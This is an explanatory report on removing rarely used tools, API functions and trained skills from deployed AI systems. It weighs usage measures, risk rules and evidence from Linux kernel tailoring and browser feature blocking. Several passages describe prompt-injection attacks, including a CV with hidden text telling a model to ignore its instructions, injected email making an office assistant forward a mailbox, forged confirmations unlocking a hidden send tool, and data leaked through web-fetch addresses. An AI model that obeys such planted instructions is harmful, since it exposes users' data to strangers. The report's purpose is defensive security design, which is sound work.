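# Removing Rarely Used Capabilities from Deployed AI Systems to Reduce Risk

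## What can be removed from an AI system, and what "rarely used" means

Capability removal means taking functions out of a deployed AI system so that attackers have less to exploit. Such a system combines a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, with software that lets the model search files, send messages, run code and take requests from other programs. Companies add these functions quickly, and few people use some of them, but even those stay open to anyone who can reach them, including attackers.

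The developers of the Linux operating system and the Chrome browser remove features that hardly anyone uses. Whether AI companies should do the same depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether people rarely use a capability, whether it is dangerous, and whether removing it lowers the total risk.

In this report, "capability" means anything a deployed AI system can do or lets its users do. Other authors use the word more narrowly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for instance, uses it only for what the model itself can do, and calls the email accounts and other resources that people connect to the model "affordances".

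### An office assistant with forty tools

A company might give its office staff an AI assistant with about 40 tools, which are outside functions that the model can call. The assistant mostly uses a handful of them, the ones that search files, read messages, draft replies, and check the calendar. The others include tools for setting an out-of-office reply, converting files between formats, exporting the payroll, and forwarding a whole mailbox to an outside address.

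The assistant is imaginary, but the number comes from Copilot, the coding assistant made by the code-hosting company GitHub. GitHub counted about 40 built-in tools in Copilot and cut the set that the model receives at the start to 13, which it chose using usage statistics and performance data. These tools cover reading the structure of a code repository, reading and editing files, searching, and using the terminal.

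GitHub shortened Copilot's tool list to improve speed and quality. With the full list, Copilot's success rate on benchmark tasks was 2 to 5 percentage points lower, and it ignored explicit instructions and called unnecessary tools. The AI company Anthropic also reports in *Tool search tool* that its Claude models become much worse at choosing tools when they have more than 30 to 50, while a given request needs three to five. Developers therefore have a reason other than security to shorten their tool lists, and the resulting gain in accuracy does not show that the system is more secure.

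### How an attacker reaches a tool

The attack surface of a system is all the points at which an attacker can feed input to it or make it act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts the points where an attacker can try to extract data, in NIST's *attack surface* entry. The attack surface of a house takes in the doors, the windows and the letterbox, and also the cellar window that nobody has opened for years. For the office assistant it takes in every incoming email and every tool. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and concluded that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges this surface. (An agent is a system in which the model plans and acts through tools.)

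Some tools enlarge an AI system's attack surface more than others. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) sorts tools into three tiers of risk. Low-risk tools only read or summarise. Medium-risk tools make changes that the user can reverse, such as moving a file. High-risk tools do something irreversible, visible to outsiders or financial, such as sending an email or transferring money. The paper defines the attack surface at any step as the number of medium- and high-risk tools visible to the model. A weighted version counts each medium-risk tool as 1 and each high-risk tool as 4. Low-risk tools count as zero in both versions, so removing 27 read-only tools from a 40-tool assistant would leave the attack surface unchanged. This seems to understate the risk of read-only tools, which can still bring an attacker's text into the system, but it shows why the total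 number of tools is a poor measure of risk.

Unused tools are a worry because of prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden text in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. David C explains that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this, and he advises designers to plan for the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the system's tools. The worst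 outcome for the CV scorer is an undeserved interview, but an attack on the office assistant could give a stranger access to somebody's mailbox.

Least privilege, an older rule of security engineering, says that a program should hold only the authority its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which opens with the example of an airline whose reservation agents may make and cancel bookings but may not print a flight's passenger list. Iyer and Babu apply the rule to email, where an agent that only has to summarise a message does not need tools that send, forward or delete.

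Least functionality is the rule that a system should offer only the functions its purpose needs. An office that never sends faxes, for example, can switch off its printer's fax function. NIST's 2024 requirements for organisations that hold sensitive government information include reviewing systems at regular intervals and disabling or removing functions that are "unnecessary or nonsecure". Its examples include Bluetooth and the old file transfer protocol FTP. Under least privilege, the assistant loses the mailbox-forwarding tool while it summarises a message but may get it back for another task, whereas least functionality requires the company to decide whether anyone there should have the tool at all. NIST's wording sets two separate tests, need and security, and neither is frequency of use.

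### Tools, API functions and skills in the weights

A company can withdraw capabilities from three layers of an AI system, and the work differs a great deal from one to the next.

Tools are the easiest part of an AI system to remove. The company that runs the assistant can disconnect or reconnect one in minutes, and sometimes the user can too. Visual Studio Code's *Use tools with agents*, for example, describes settings that let users of that code editor switch off a single tool or a whole group. Disconnecting a tool leaves the model's own skill intact. As *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out, a model without access to an email system cannot send email. It can still write one, though, and can send it once somebody restores the connection. A single connection can also provide several capabilities. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing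 AI agents, gives the example of GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The server lets an agent commit code and read other people's proposed changes. The paper therefore recommends assessing what an agent can do, such as executing code, rather than going through its tools one by one.

The next layer is the API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to a model. An API function is a setting, parameter or endpoint that developers can use in those requests. One example is prefill, which lets a developer write the opening words of the model's reply. Another is fine-tuning, which lets a customer train the model further on its own examples. Only the company that serves the model can withdraw an API function. The change to its servers may be small, but programs that depend on the function stop working.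 Companies therefore usually announce a deprecation, during which the function still works, some time before its retirement, when it is removed. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same dilemma for access to files, where letting an authorised user continue may be unacceptable but cutting him off at once may severely disrupt his work. The company can restore an API function later, but customers cannot recover the time they have already spent rewriting their software.

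Skills in the model's weights are the hardest to remove. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight holds a skill that a developer could delete. The developer can filter the relevant material out of the training data, but must decide to do this before training begins. It can also try to make a finished model forget the skill, which researchers call unlearning. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppression during training, describes existing unlearning methods as often brittle, because a little fine-tuning on the unwanted subject brings the skill back. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) edited models to weaken their command of the programming language Perl. With the gentler edits, which were confined to a single layer of the network, eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance. The models were small,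 with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figure may not carry over to the largest systems.

Who can reverse such a step depends on who holds the weights. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer controls all further training and can refuse to offer it to customers. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can retrain the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

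Even the word "removal" is doubtful here. *Position* (2026) defends a strict definition of unlearning, in which a model has unlearned some data only if it is practically indistinguishable from a model trained without that data. Any useful skill that came from the data must therefore disappear too. A method that keeps the skill may be worth having, but under this definition it counts as suppression rather than unlearning.

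Developers can also retire a whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which removes wanted and unwanted capabilities together. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, warns that a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when few other products depended on them. Older models are more likely to have many products that depend on them.

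### Four forms of withdrawal

Deletion is the strongest form of removal. The company takes out the code or closes the endpoint, so nobody can call the function, whatever their task or standing.

A function that is off by default stays in the product, but somebody has to switch it on. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this arrangement, which they called fail-safe defaults, because it makes mistakes easier to notice. When a system grants access only by explicit permission, an error usually causes a refusal, and the person refused soon complains. An error in a system that grants access unless a rule forbids it lets somebody in, which may go unnoticed.

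A company can also keep a function for approved users only. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers keep a list of approved users, so that in an emergency they can cut off everyone else while outside auditors, for example, keep their access. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a company rejects this option because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

Requiring approval to use a function is usually a weaker step than switching it off by default, at least if few people turn it back on and the danger is prompt injection against ordinary users. If the customer is the attacker, requiring approval is the stronger step, because customers can turn a function on themselves but cannot approve their own access.

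Task-level hiding is the weakest form of removal. The tool stays installed, but the model sees it only when the current task needs it. GitHub did this with the Copilot tools outside its core 13, sorting them into four groups (notebooks, web, workspace and testing) that the model can open as needed. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the model started with only the name and description of each deferred tool and loaded the full definition after a search. Anthropic offers developers much the same mechanism.

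In these products the model opens the group or runs the search, and an attacker could presumably inject an instruction to do so. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem with file permissions. They wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one must also check whether O'Hara can change the rule about who may read it.

Iyer and Babu's version of hiding takes that decision away from the model. Their software withholds the send tool until a trusted source, such as the user's own confirmation, has established the recipient, and the platform must refuse calls to any tool that is not on the visible list. The defence failed when they let injected text forge the confirmation. Hiding a tool is a security measure only if the platform also blocks calls to it; otherwise it just shortens the list of tools the model sees.

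### What "rarely used" can mean

GitHub's notebook tools fell outside the core set, but a data scientist who works in notebooks all day may call them constantly. GitHub's announcement doesn't include figures for how many people used them or how often. "Rarely used" can mean that a capability has few users, that each user seldom calls it, or that it makes up little of the activity in an average session. These measures can differ widely. Suppose 10,000 people each use the office assistant for 20 sessions a month, for a total of 200,000 sessions.

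| Tool | People who use it in a month | Uses by each of those people | Uses per 100 sessions, all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an out-of-office reply | 6,000 (60%) | 1 | 3 |
| Convert a file | 50 (0.5%) | 4,000 | 100 |
| Export the payroll | 20 (0.2%) | 30 | 0.3 |
| Forward a whole mailbox | 10 (0.1%) | 1 | 0.005 |

The file converter is one of the busiest tools in the product by volume because 50 people run large batches through it, but it looks like a candidate for removal if judged by number of users. The out-of-office tool has many users but low volume, since most of the staff use it only once each. The payroll export appears in very few sessions, but 20 people rely on it more than once a session.

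Even the per-session figure depends on what the company counts. Browser makers rely on use counters, which keep a running total of a feature's use and usually report it as a share of sessions or page loads. If the 50 people use the converter in every session, such a counter would show 1,000 sessions out of 200,000, or 0.5%, but not the 200,000 conversions.

Only the mailbox tool is rare on every count. It is also dangerous, but nobody could tell that from the table. Iyer and Babu put sending an ordinary email in the same high-risk tier, and office staff do that all day. The converter has few users and would probably be of little use to a thief.

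If a company deleted the mailbox tool, it would inconvenience ten people a month, and an attacker who wanted the mailbox might still be able to get it out through the ordinary send tool, one message at a time. The evidence therefore has to show whether total harm falls when a developer withdraws a rarely used capability, after counting the attacks that succeed by another route and the work that its few users can no longer do.

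## The argument for removal and where it can fail

Only ten people a month use the office assistant's mailbox-forwarding tool, so its benefit is small. Low use does not reduce the danger in the same way, because an attacker who hides an instruction in an email can ask the model to forward a mailbox as easily as to check a calendar. Developers also tend to test rarely used functions less, so the tool is more likely to contain an undiscovered mistake. If all this is right, the company loses very little by deleting the tool and removes one route for attack.

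Rare use implies a small benefit only if each use is worth about as much as a use of any other capability. The argument is therefore weaker for capabilities like restoring lost files, which people seldom need but value highly when they do.

Whether rare use protects a tool from attackers depends on what the tool does. It gives no protection if the tool sends messages, deletes data or makes payments, because the attacker's text can reach the model through another source and cause it to call the tool. Rare use does offer some protection when a tool only brings content in. If staff have the assistant import pages from an old company wiki twice a year, text that an attacker has planted in the wiki normally reaches the model only on those two occasions.

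The point about testing goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder, who support it only in part. They advised designers to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, because errors that open an unwanted path "will not be noticed during normal use". People doing their ordinary work do not try improper paths, however busy the function, so heavy use is weak evidence that a function is secure. They relied on line-by-line inspection to find such errors, so a better version of the argument is that each deleted function leaves inspectors less to read.

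Testing the tool matters even less with prompt injection, because the weakness is in the model that calls the tool. The mailbox tool may have flawless code and still forward whatever messages the model requests. For AI tools, the argument for removal therefore rests mostly on what the tool can reach.

### From a warning to a measure

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege. But they did not regard any of their design principles as an absolute rule. They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings", and that a designer who finds a violation should check whether the trouble it points to is accounted for or unimportant. On that reading, an idle, dangerous tool calls for a review, but not necessarily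 removal.

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed a way to compare the security of different versions of a system, such as one with a function and one without it. They counted opportunities for attack instead of bugs in the code or published vulnerability reports. Their count covers the targets an attacker wants, the things that help the attacker reach them, the channels available, and the access rights attached to them.

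*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) weights each opportunity for attack by dividing the damage an attacker could do through a function, channel or item of data by the effort needed to reach it. It adds up these ratios separately for functions, channels and data. A function that runs with full privileges and that anyone can call therefore gets a much higher weight than one that needs an administrator's login.

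The sum does not include how often people use a function, so an unused function adds as much as a heavily used one with the same privileges. This is the formal version of the argument for removal. Deleting a function can also never raise the total, because no ratio is negative. But the calculation does not account for what attackers do once their preferred route is closed.

### What standards and the law ask for

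NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes least functionality as control CM-7. Under the control, as reproduced in STIGViewer's *Least Functionality*, an organisation configures its systems to provide only the capabilities it specifies, and prohibits or restricts the functions and services it lists. The accompanying discussion, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-7 Mappings*, also has organisations "consider removing unused or unnecessary software", which makes lack of use a reason to consider removal. NIST last revised the catalogue in August 2025 and listed no change to this control.

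NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence". In a January outline for systems that make predictions, NIST (2026) adapted least privilege but did not list least functionality among its example controls. But the list was incomplete, and the outline assumes that organisations already apply NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which include least functionality. NIST plans a separate volume on agents and hopes to finish the series in 2027.

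*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 framework by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, had already applied the idea of withdrawal to advanced AI models, but for emergencies. In its scenario, a developer discovers a dangerous capability after release and needs a milder response than a shutdown, such as restricting a feature or a group of users. A company that removes rarely used functions acts before it has any such evidence of danger. The framework also covers only models that developers serve through an interface they control.

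The closest match to the office assistant is in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks. It describes a plugin that developers tried and dropped for a better one, but which the agent can still call. It also describes a tool installed for reading documents that can modify and delete them too. OWASP advises developers to give an agent only the tools it needs and to remove unneeded functions from those tools. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app makers similar advice and recommends limiting Android permissions too.

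OWASP replaced the 2025 list in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and the advice still includes minimising tools, their functions and their permissions. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and incident data agree most clearly. However, the category also includes tools with excessive permissions and agents that act without approval, so its rise does not show how much harm idle tools cause.

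The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software, makes the principle a legal duty. Its first annex requires manufacturers to design, develop and produce their products "to limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces". This duty applies from 11 December 2027. What it requires for a given product depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so the Act does not oblige anyone to delete a function merely because few people use it. The Act covers an assistant that customers install and the manufacturer's cloud processing that the assistant needs to work, but generally not a service that exists only as a website.

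### A rule for weighing removal

None of these texts explains how to weigh a small benefit against a small chance of a large loss. One way is to put both in money per year and remove the function when

p × H × q + u > n × d + M / T

The left side is what the company gains from removal. The yearly chance of an attack through the function is p, the harm it would do is H, and q is the share of such attacks that removal would stop rather than divert to another route. The company also saves the yearly upkeep, u. On the right, n is the number of uses in a year, and d is how much more each use is worth than the best substitute. M is the one-off cost of moving users to that substitute, spread over T years.

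The table applies the rule to two of the assistant's tools. All the figures are invented, and the numbers of uses follow from the imaginary office described earlier.

| Yearly figures (all invented) | Forward a whole mailbox | Export the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack through the tool (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Harm from an attack (H) | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Share of attacks that removal stops (q) | 25% | 75% |
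| Upkeep (u) | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| Gain from removal | £3,500 | £7,500 |
| Uses (n) | 120 | 7,200 |
| Extra value of each use (d) | £15 | £2 |
| Migration cost, spread over three years (M / T) | £1,000 | £4,000 |
| Loss from removal | £2,800 | £18,400 |

The company should delete the mailbox tool and keep the payroll export. Deleting the export would gain the company only £9,500, even if that stopped every attack through it. But a company that chose what to remove by session counts alone would probably have deleted the export.

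Heavy use can also be misleading. The file converter runs 2.4 million times a year, but if a free desktop program converts the same batches just as well, d is zero and the effort of switching is the only reason not to remove the converter.

The case for deleting the mailbox tool is fragile because attackers may switch to the ordinary send tool. If so many switched that deletion stopped fewer than about 16% of the attacks, the company would do better to keep the mailbox tool. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a related idea, the work factor, which compares the work needed to get round a protection with the attacker's resources. They warned that it is very hard to estimate reliably when the attacker has to search for a flaw or wait for one to appear.

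The chance of attack, p, is no easier to estimate. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP found prompt injection would not make its top ten if the list ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. If so, an estimate of p from those databases would reflect other organisations' defences as well as the danger. An average also understates a loss large enough to ruin the company, and it does not show that customers may bear the harm while the company saves on upkeep.

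Restricting or supervising the tool may be better than deleting it. OWASP gives three remedies for an email assistant that an attacker could trick into forwarding messages: a tool that can only read, a read-only permission on the mail account, or a person who checks and sends each draft. Suppose the company keeps the mailbox tool but asks the user to approve each use, and that each approval costs £1 of the user's time and the checks stop as many attacks as deletion would. The company avoids £2,000 of expected harm for £120 a year, a net gain of £1,880, compared with £700 from deletion. Approval costs little because the tool is rarely used, so the low usage that suggests deleting a tool also makes it cheaper to guard. The comparison depends on users recognising fraudulent requests.

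### Counting routes instead of tools

Many of the attacks that worry designers need two tools, one that reads outside content containing the attacker's instructions and one that sends data out. If an agent has 12 tools that read outside content and 5 that send data, there are 12 × 5 = 60 possible routes. Removing two of the tools that send data leaves 12 × 3 = 36 routes, so cutting about 12% of the tools (2 of 17) eliminates 40% of the routes.

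Removing two readers instead would leave 10 × 5 = 50 routes, a cut of only 17%. Each sender belongs to 12 routes and each reader to 5, so cutting from the shorter list removes more routes. Rarely used senders are also better to remove than rarely used readers, because an idle reader seldom lets an attacker's text in, while an idle sender is available whenever the model has read something hostile.

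Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk tiers, which label tools individually, do not capture cases where a tool is harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others. Their measure also leaves out read-only tools, so removing six of the 12 readers would not change it, even though the number of routes would fall from 60 to 30.

A 40% cut in routes is still not a 40% cut in risk, because an attacker needs only one route that works. If the three remaining senders can all reach an outside address, removing the other two may barely hinder the attacker. The cut helps much more if the two removed senders were the only ones that could reach strangers. Some tools also belong on both the reader and sender lists. A tool that fetches web pages reads outside content, but it can also send data, because the model can write private information into the address it requests. A developer who lists it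 only as a reader will miss a route by which data can leave.

### When fewer tools mean more risk

Most arguments for pruning assume that a smaller set of tools is never more dangerous than a larger one. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. The paper describes a system that narrows an agent's tools at each step and that sharply reduced successful attacks in tests. In the paper's risk model, if every tool in the set T₁ is also in the set T₂, then R(T₁) ≤ R(T₂), where R is the risk of exposing a set. The paper assumes this inequality without deriving it, and presents it as formalising the intuition that restricting tools "can only reduce the agent's potential attack surface".

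The assumption holds for a determined attacker who completely controls the model. He can ignore any tool he does not want, so removing one never helps him. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to plan for this situation. But expected risk also depends on what the agent and its users do during ordinary use, and removing a tool can change that.

Some agents have both a narrow tool for sending files and a command shell, which lets them run any command on a computer. If the shell can reach the network, deleting the narrow tool reduces risk very little, because the agent can still send files with a command. In the decision rule, q is then close to zero. The inequality still holds, since the risk has not gone up, but the company has given up a tool for almost no benefit.

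The inequality fails when losing a narrow tool leads the agent to use a broader one. Suppose the company deletes a rarely used tool that can only move files into an archive folder. The next time somebody asks the agent to archive a file, it writes a shell command, and a mistake in that command could overwrite or delete other files, which the old tool could not have done. Researchers have begun to test how often agents choose a more powerful tool than the task needs, and the answer bears directly on whether removing tools is safe.

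The effect can reverse the result for the mailbox tool. Deleting it prevented £2,000 of expected harm a year and saved £1,500 on upkeep. But if deletion also leads the assistant to handle mail through improvised scripts, and these add one percentage point to the yearly chance of the same £400,000 loss, the added expected harm is £4,000 a year. The company is then £500 a year worse off, not counting the value of the lost uses.

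Betser and colleagues recognise that an agent can have too few tools, which they call insufficient agency. Their example is an agent that fails at a task because it has no tool for reading files. They treat this mainly as a failure to finish the work. Giving up is fairly safe, but a workaround by the agent or its users may not be. For example, staff who lose a convenient function may connect an outside service that does far more. The new set of tools is then no longer a subset of the old one, so the inequality does not apply.

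Some tools also exist to prevent harm. A function that restores deleted files or checks a recipient's identity may go unused for months, but removing it makes the next mistake more harmful. Without the identity check, an ordinary assistant would still send the message, whereas Iyer and Babu's design would at least fail safely by keeping the send tool hidden.

A developer should therefore deal with the broadest tools first. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command, and suggests a dedicated file-writing tool for an application that only needs to write files. Replacing one shell tool with eight narrow tools could make a system safer even if it raised the number of tools from 17 to 24. The assumption in AgenTRIM doesn't show which of those two sets is safer, because neither contains the other.

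Restricting permissions is another way to deal with substitution. OWASP recommends that the systems behind the tools, such as the mail server or the database, check whether an action is allowed. If the agent's mail account doesn't have permission to send, both the send tool and any script that uses the account will fail, so deleting the tool hardly matters. The agent might still get data out through another service, so the developer has to restrict permissions on each one.

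### Dependence that nobody planned

The rule can also miss some of the harm that removal does to users. Hyrum's law, named after the Google software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises. Programmers may come to rely on the order in which results arrive or the exact wording of an error message. To prevent such dependence, the designers of the programming language Go randomised the order in which a program goes through one common type of collection.

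Suppose the office assistant's mailbox tool writes a line to a log each time it runs, and a script that the auditors wrote years ago reads this log every night without ever calling the tool. The company counts 120 uses a year and asks the ten people who forward mailboxes each month whether they can manage without the tool. It then deletes the tool, which breaks the audit. The company's values for n and M were both too low, and it could not have learned this from the count of uses.

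Language models have an unusually large number of observable behaviours, including the length, layout and phrasing of their replies. A customer's program might find the answer in a reply by looking for a heading that the model has always happened to use. Disconnecting a tool risks changing relatively few of these behaviours, but retraining the model to weaken a skill can change many at once, including some unrelated to the skill.

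Hyrum's law cannot justify keeping everything, because it doesn't measure how many people depend on a given behaviour or how much they would lose. But unplanned dependence grows as more people use a function for longer, so removal is least disruptive before launch or soon after. The abandoned plugin in OWASP's example is an easy case, since its developers had already chosen a replacement and few people, if any, would have had time to build on it.

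## What operating systems and browsers have learned from retiring features

A function is easiest to remove before anyone depends on it, but it is too late for that in Linux and the main web browsers. Some of their interfaces have been public for decades, and their developers usually cannot know who has built on them, though they still remove some. Researchers have measured how much of these systems programs still need, and how many known weaknesses removing the rest would eliminate.

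### How many Linux interfaces programs need

*A Study of Modern Linux API Usage and Compatibility* (Tsai, Jain and colleagues, 2016) examined the use of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things like open a file or send data over a network. The researchers analysed the compiled code of all 30,976 software packages in the Ubuntu and Debian repository to list the calls that each program could make. They then weighted the packages using installation records from more than 2.9 million systems. Their measure, API importance, is the probability that a randomly chosen system has at least one program that needs a given call.

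Of the 320 system calls, 224 had an importance of 100%. Another 33 mattered on more than a tenth of systems, and 44 on less than a tenth. No program in the repository used 18 of them, and ten of those 18 had no working function, only a name left in the kernel's header files.

The system call ioctl takes a code for the operation a program wants, often one specific to a device. Linux defined 635 of these codes. Tsai and colleagues found at least one program using each of 280 codes, but only 52 were needed everywhere. Counting only system calls would make ioctl look indispensable and hide the 355 operations that no program in the repository used.

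Records of which calls applications use are also an imperfect guide to which calls are needed. Version 3.1 of the kernel dropped the call nfsservctl, yet it still had an importance of 7% because some file-sharing programs try it in case they are running on an older kernel. No application used the call restart_syscall, but the kernel itself relies on it. *Loupe* (2023) later studied more than 100 popular applications. For one group of them, recording the calls that programs made as they ran produced a list of 142, but the programs needed only 37 of those calls to work.

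The 2016 figures count installed programs, whether or not anybody opens them. Tsai and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot distinguish a call that is critical to a few people from one that only unimportant software uses. Even a call of low importance can take a long time to remove. Developers had spent 15 years telling programmers to replace a call named signal, which had caused security problems, but 32-bit Linux still included it because many old applications still used it.

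### Building a kernel without the unused parts

Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, built Linux kernels that left out unused code. Linux has more than 11,000 build options, and distributors such as Ubuntu switch on as many as they can because they do not know what each customer will need. The researchers ran a web server under a realistic load and recorded which kernel functions it used. Their software then found a small set of options that included those functions. The standard Ubuntu kernel had 8,670 source files, and the tailored one had 1,121. A second tailored kernel, for a workstation that shared files over a network, had 1,423. Both tailored kernels ran about as fast as the standard one.

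They defined the attack surface as all the functions an attacker could reach through the calls available to him, and measured it by size, complexity and past flaws. It shrank by about 50% to 85%, depending on the measure. The standard kernel contained 848 functions that developers had patched to fix vulnerabilities listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The web server's kernel contained 338 of them, 60% fewer, and the workstation's contained 429.

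Kurmus and colleagues also support the argument that rarely used code contains more undiscovered mistakes, since developers mostly fix what users report and a function with few users produces few reports. Their example is RDS, a rarely used type of network connection. In 2010 somebody published an attack that used a flaw in RDS to give an ordinary account extra privileges on a machine. The attack could work even if the machine's owner never used RDS. The tailored kernels left RDS out, so they would have been immune.

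Their totals do not support the argument, though. About 1% of the 34,880 functions kept in the web server's kernel had a patched vulnerability, compared with about 0.26% of the roughly 196,000 functions dropped. Code in use was therefore nearly four times as likely to have a recorded flaw. (The paper's text says that the kept functions had fewer vulnerabilities on average, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.) Kurmus and colleagues suspect that the record is biased because people audit heavily used code more and document its flaws better, and they cite earlier studies that found more bugs in device drivers than elsewhere in the kernel. They may well be right, but then the absence of recorded flaws in an idle function is very weak evidence that it is safe, since it could also mean that nobody has looked.

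The method requires a machine with a stable workload. The trace for the web server covered about 17 minutes, so it would have missed a function that runs only at the end of the financial year. The trace also missed eight options that the kernels needed, which the researchers added by hand.

### Weighing browser features one by one

Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017), in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, measured both the benefits of removing browser features and how much removal breaks websites. They divided the functions that Firefox offers to websites into 74 standards, such as those for 3D graphics and phone vibration. For each standard, they picked up to 40 popular sites that used it. Two students each visited every site twice, for a minute each time, first with an ordinary browser and then with the standard blocked. A site counted as broken if the student could not do the same things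 on the second visit. The students worked separately and agreed about 97% of the time.

For more than 60% of the standards, the students saw no difference when that standard alone was blocked. To estimate danger, the researchers counted past vulnerabilities, published attacks, and the lines of code that existed only to support each standard. They counted 22 serious vulnerabilities since 2010 in WebGL, the 3D graphics standard, which fewer than 1% of sites needed. They found none in the standard that lets a page respond to clicks, which about a third of sites needed. These figures make WebGL an obvious candidate for blocking, but a use counter alone could not have singled it out, because many other standards were just as rarely used and had no known vulnerabilities.

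The researchers then tested two sets of blocked standards on 330 sites.

| | Cautious set | Aggressive set |
|---|---|---|
| Standards blocked, out of 74 | 15 | 45 (42 elsewhere in the paper) |
| Share of the standards' past vulnerabilities avoided | 52% | 72% |
| Popular sites broken | 7.1% | 15.7% |
| Less popular sites broken | 3.9% | 11.6% |

Blocking the first 15 standards provided most of the security benefit. Blocking about 30 more would have avoided another 20 percentage points of past vulnerabilities, but it more than doubled the share of broken sites.

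The 52% is a share of only the vulnerabilities that the researchers traced to the 74 standards, and most of Firefox's recorded vulnerabilities were in other parts of the browser. The cautious set would have avoided 89 vulnerabilities, or about 6% of the 1,513 that the researchers reviewed, leaving attackers many others to try.

It is also uncertain how much the blocking would disrupt, because one-minute visits without logging in cannot reveal problems with video calls or online banking. Snyder and colleagues intended the blocking mainly for sites that a user has no reason to trust yet, and their browser extension lets the user restore functions site by site. With the aggressive set blocked, YouTube needed three standards restored, Google's word processor two and Google Maps one.

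They kept one standard, cryptography, on by default for safety. Their extension replaces each blocked function with a stand-in that returns an empty value, so that the rest of the page keeps running. If a site requested a random number to protect a login and silently received nothing, the block would have made the user less safe.

### When stripping code creates new openings

All of these measurements are based on the assumption that deleting code leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, showed that this can be false. They looked at gadgets, which are short runs of instructions already present in a program. An attacker who has taken control of a running program but cannot insert his own code can chain gadgets together to do what he wants. Several research groups had built debloating tools, which strip unneeded code from programs, and had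 offered a fall in the number of gadgets as evidence of better security.

Brown and Pande used two such tools to make 21 stripped versions of 13 programs, and every version had fewer gadgets than the original. But removing source code changes how the compiler arranges the rest, which creates gadgets that the original did not have. In one function of libcurl, a file-transfer library, deleting eight lines removed one gadget and created two. In 12 of the 21 versions, most of the remaining gadgets were new.

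The range of operations that the gadgets allow matters to an attacker. Stripping reduced that range on at least one measure, without increasing it on any, in 15 of the 21 versions, and left it unchanged in two. In the other four, the range grew on at least one measure, so the stripped program gave an attacker something the original had not. Betser and colleagues assume that a smaller set of tools is never riskier, but that assumption doesn't cover such a case, because the stripped program is not a subset of the original.

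*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) tested ten tools for removing unwanted features on 20 programs, from simple file utilities to a web server. On the ten more complex programs, only 22% of attempts produced a program that could complete a performance test. Across all 20 programs, only 13% of attempts removed the unwanted features and kept the wanted ones working.

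Most of that success came from tools that removed library code the program could never call, which succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts. The other tools tried to remove working features that a particular user did not want, and they succeeded six times, in under 4% of attempts. Many of their failed attempts produced programs that crashed or gave wrong results. Others produced programs that ran properly but still contained the feature the tool was supposed to remove.

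The security gains were small as well. The tools reliably moved code around, so an attack written for the original program would fail on the stripped one until the attacker rewrote it. Otherwise, Brown and colleagues found little change in what an attacker could do with the remaining gadgets. They did not count the vulnerabilities removed, because they think past ones are a poor guide. In their view, patching a known flaw usually takes less effort and is safer than deleting code, and nobody can tell whether a deletion has removed an unknown flaw. Two of the ten tools were their own, and one of those failed on every program.

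These results do not contradict the kernel study, because the two methods identify features differently. Kurmus and colleagues used switches that Linux developers had built and maintained, so people who knew the code had already marked where each feature began and ended. The debloating tools had to infer feature boundaries, usually from runs of the program on sample tasks.

### Linux deletes its old network code

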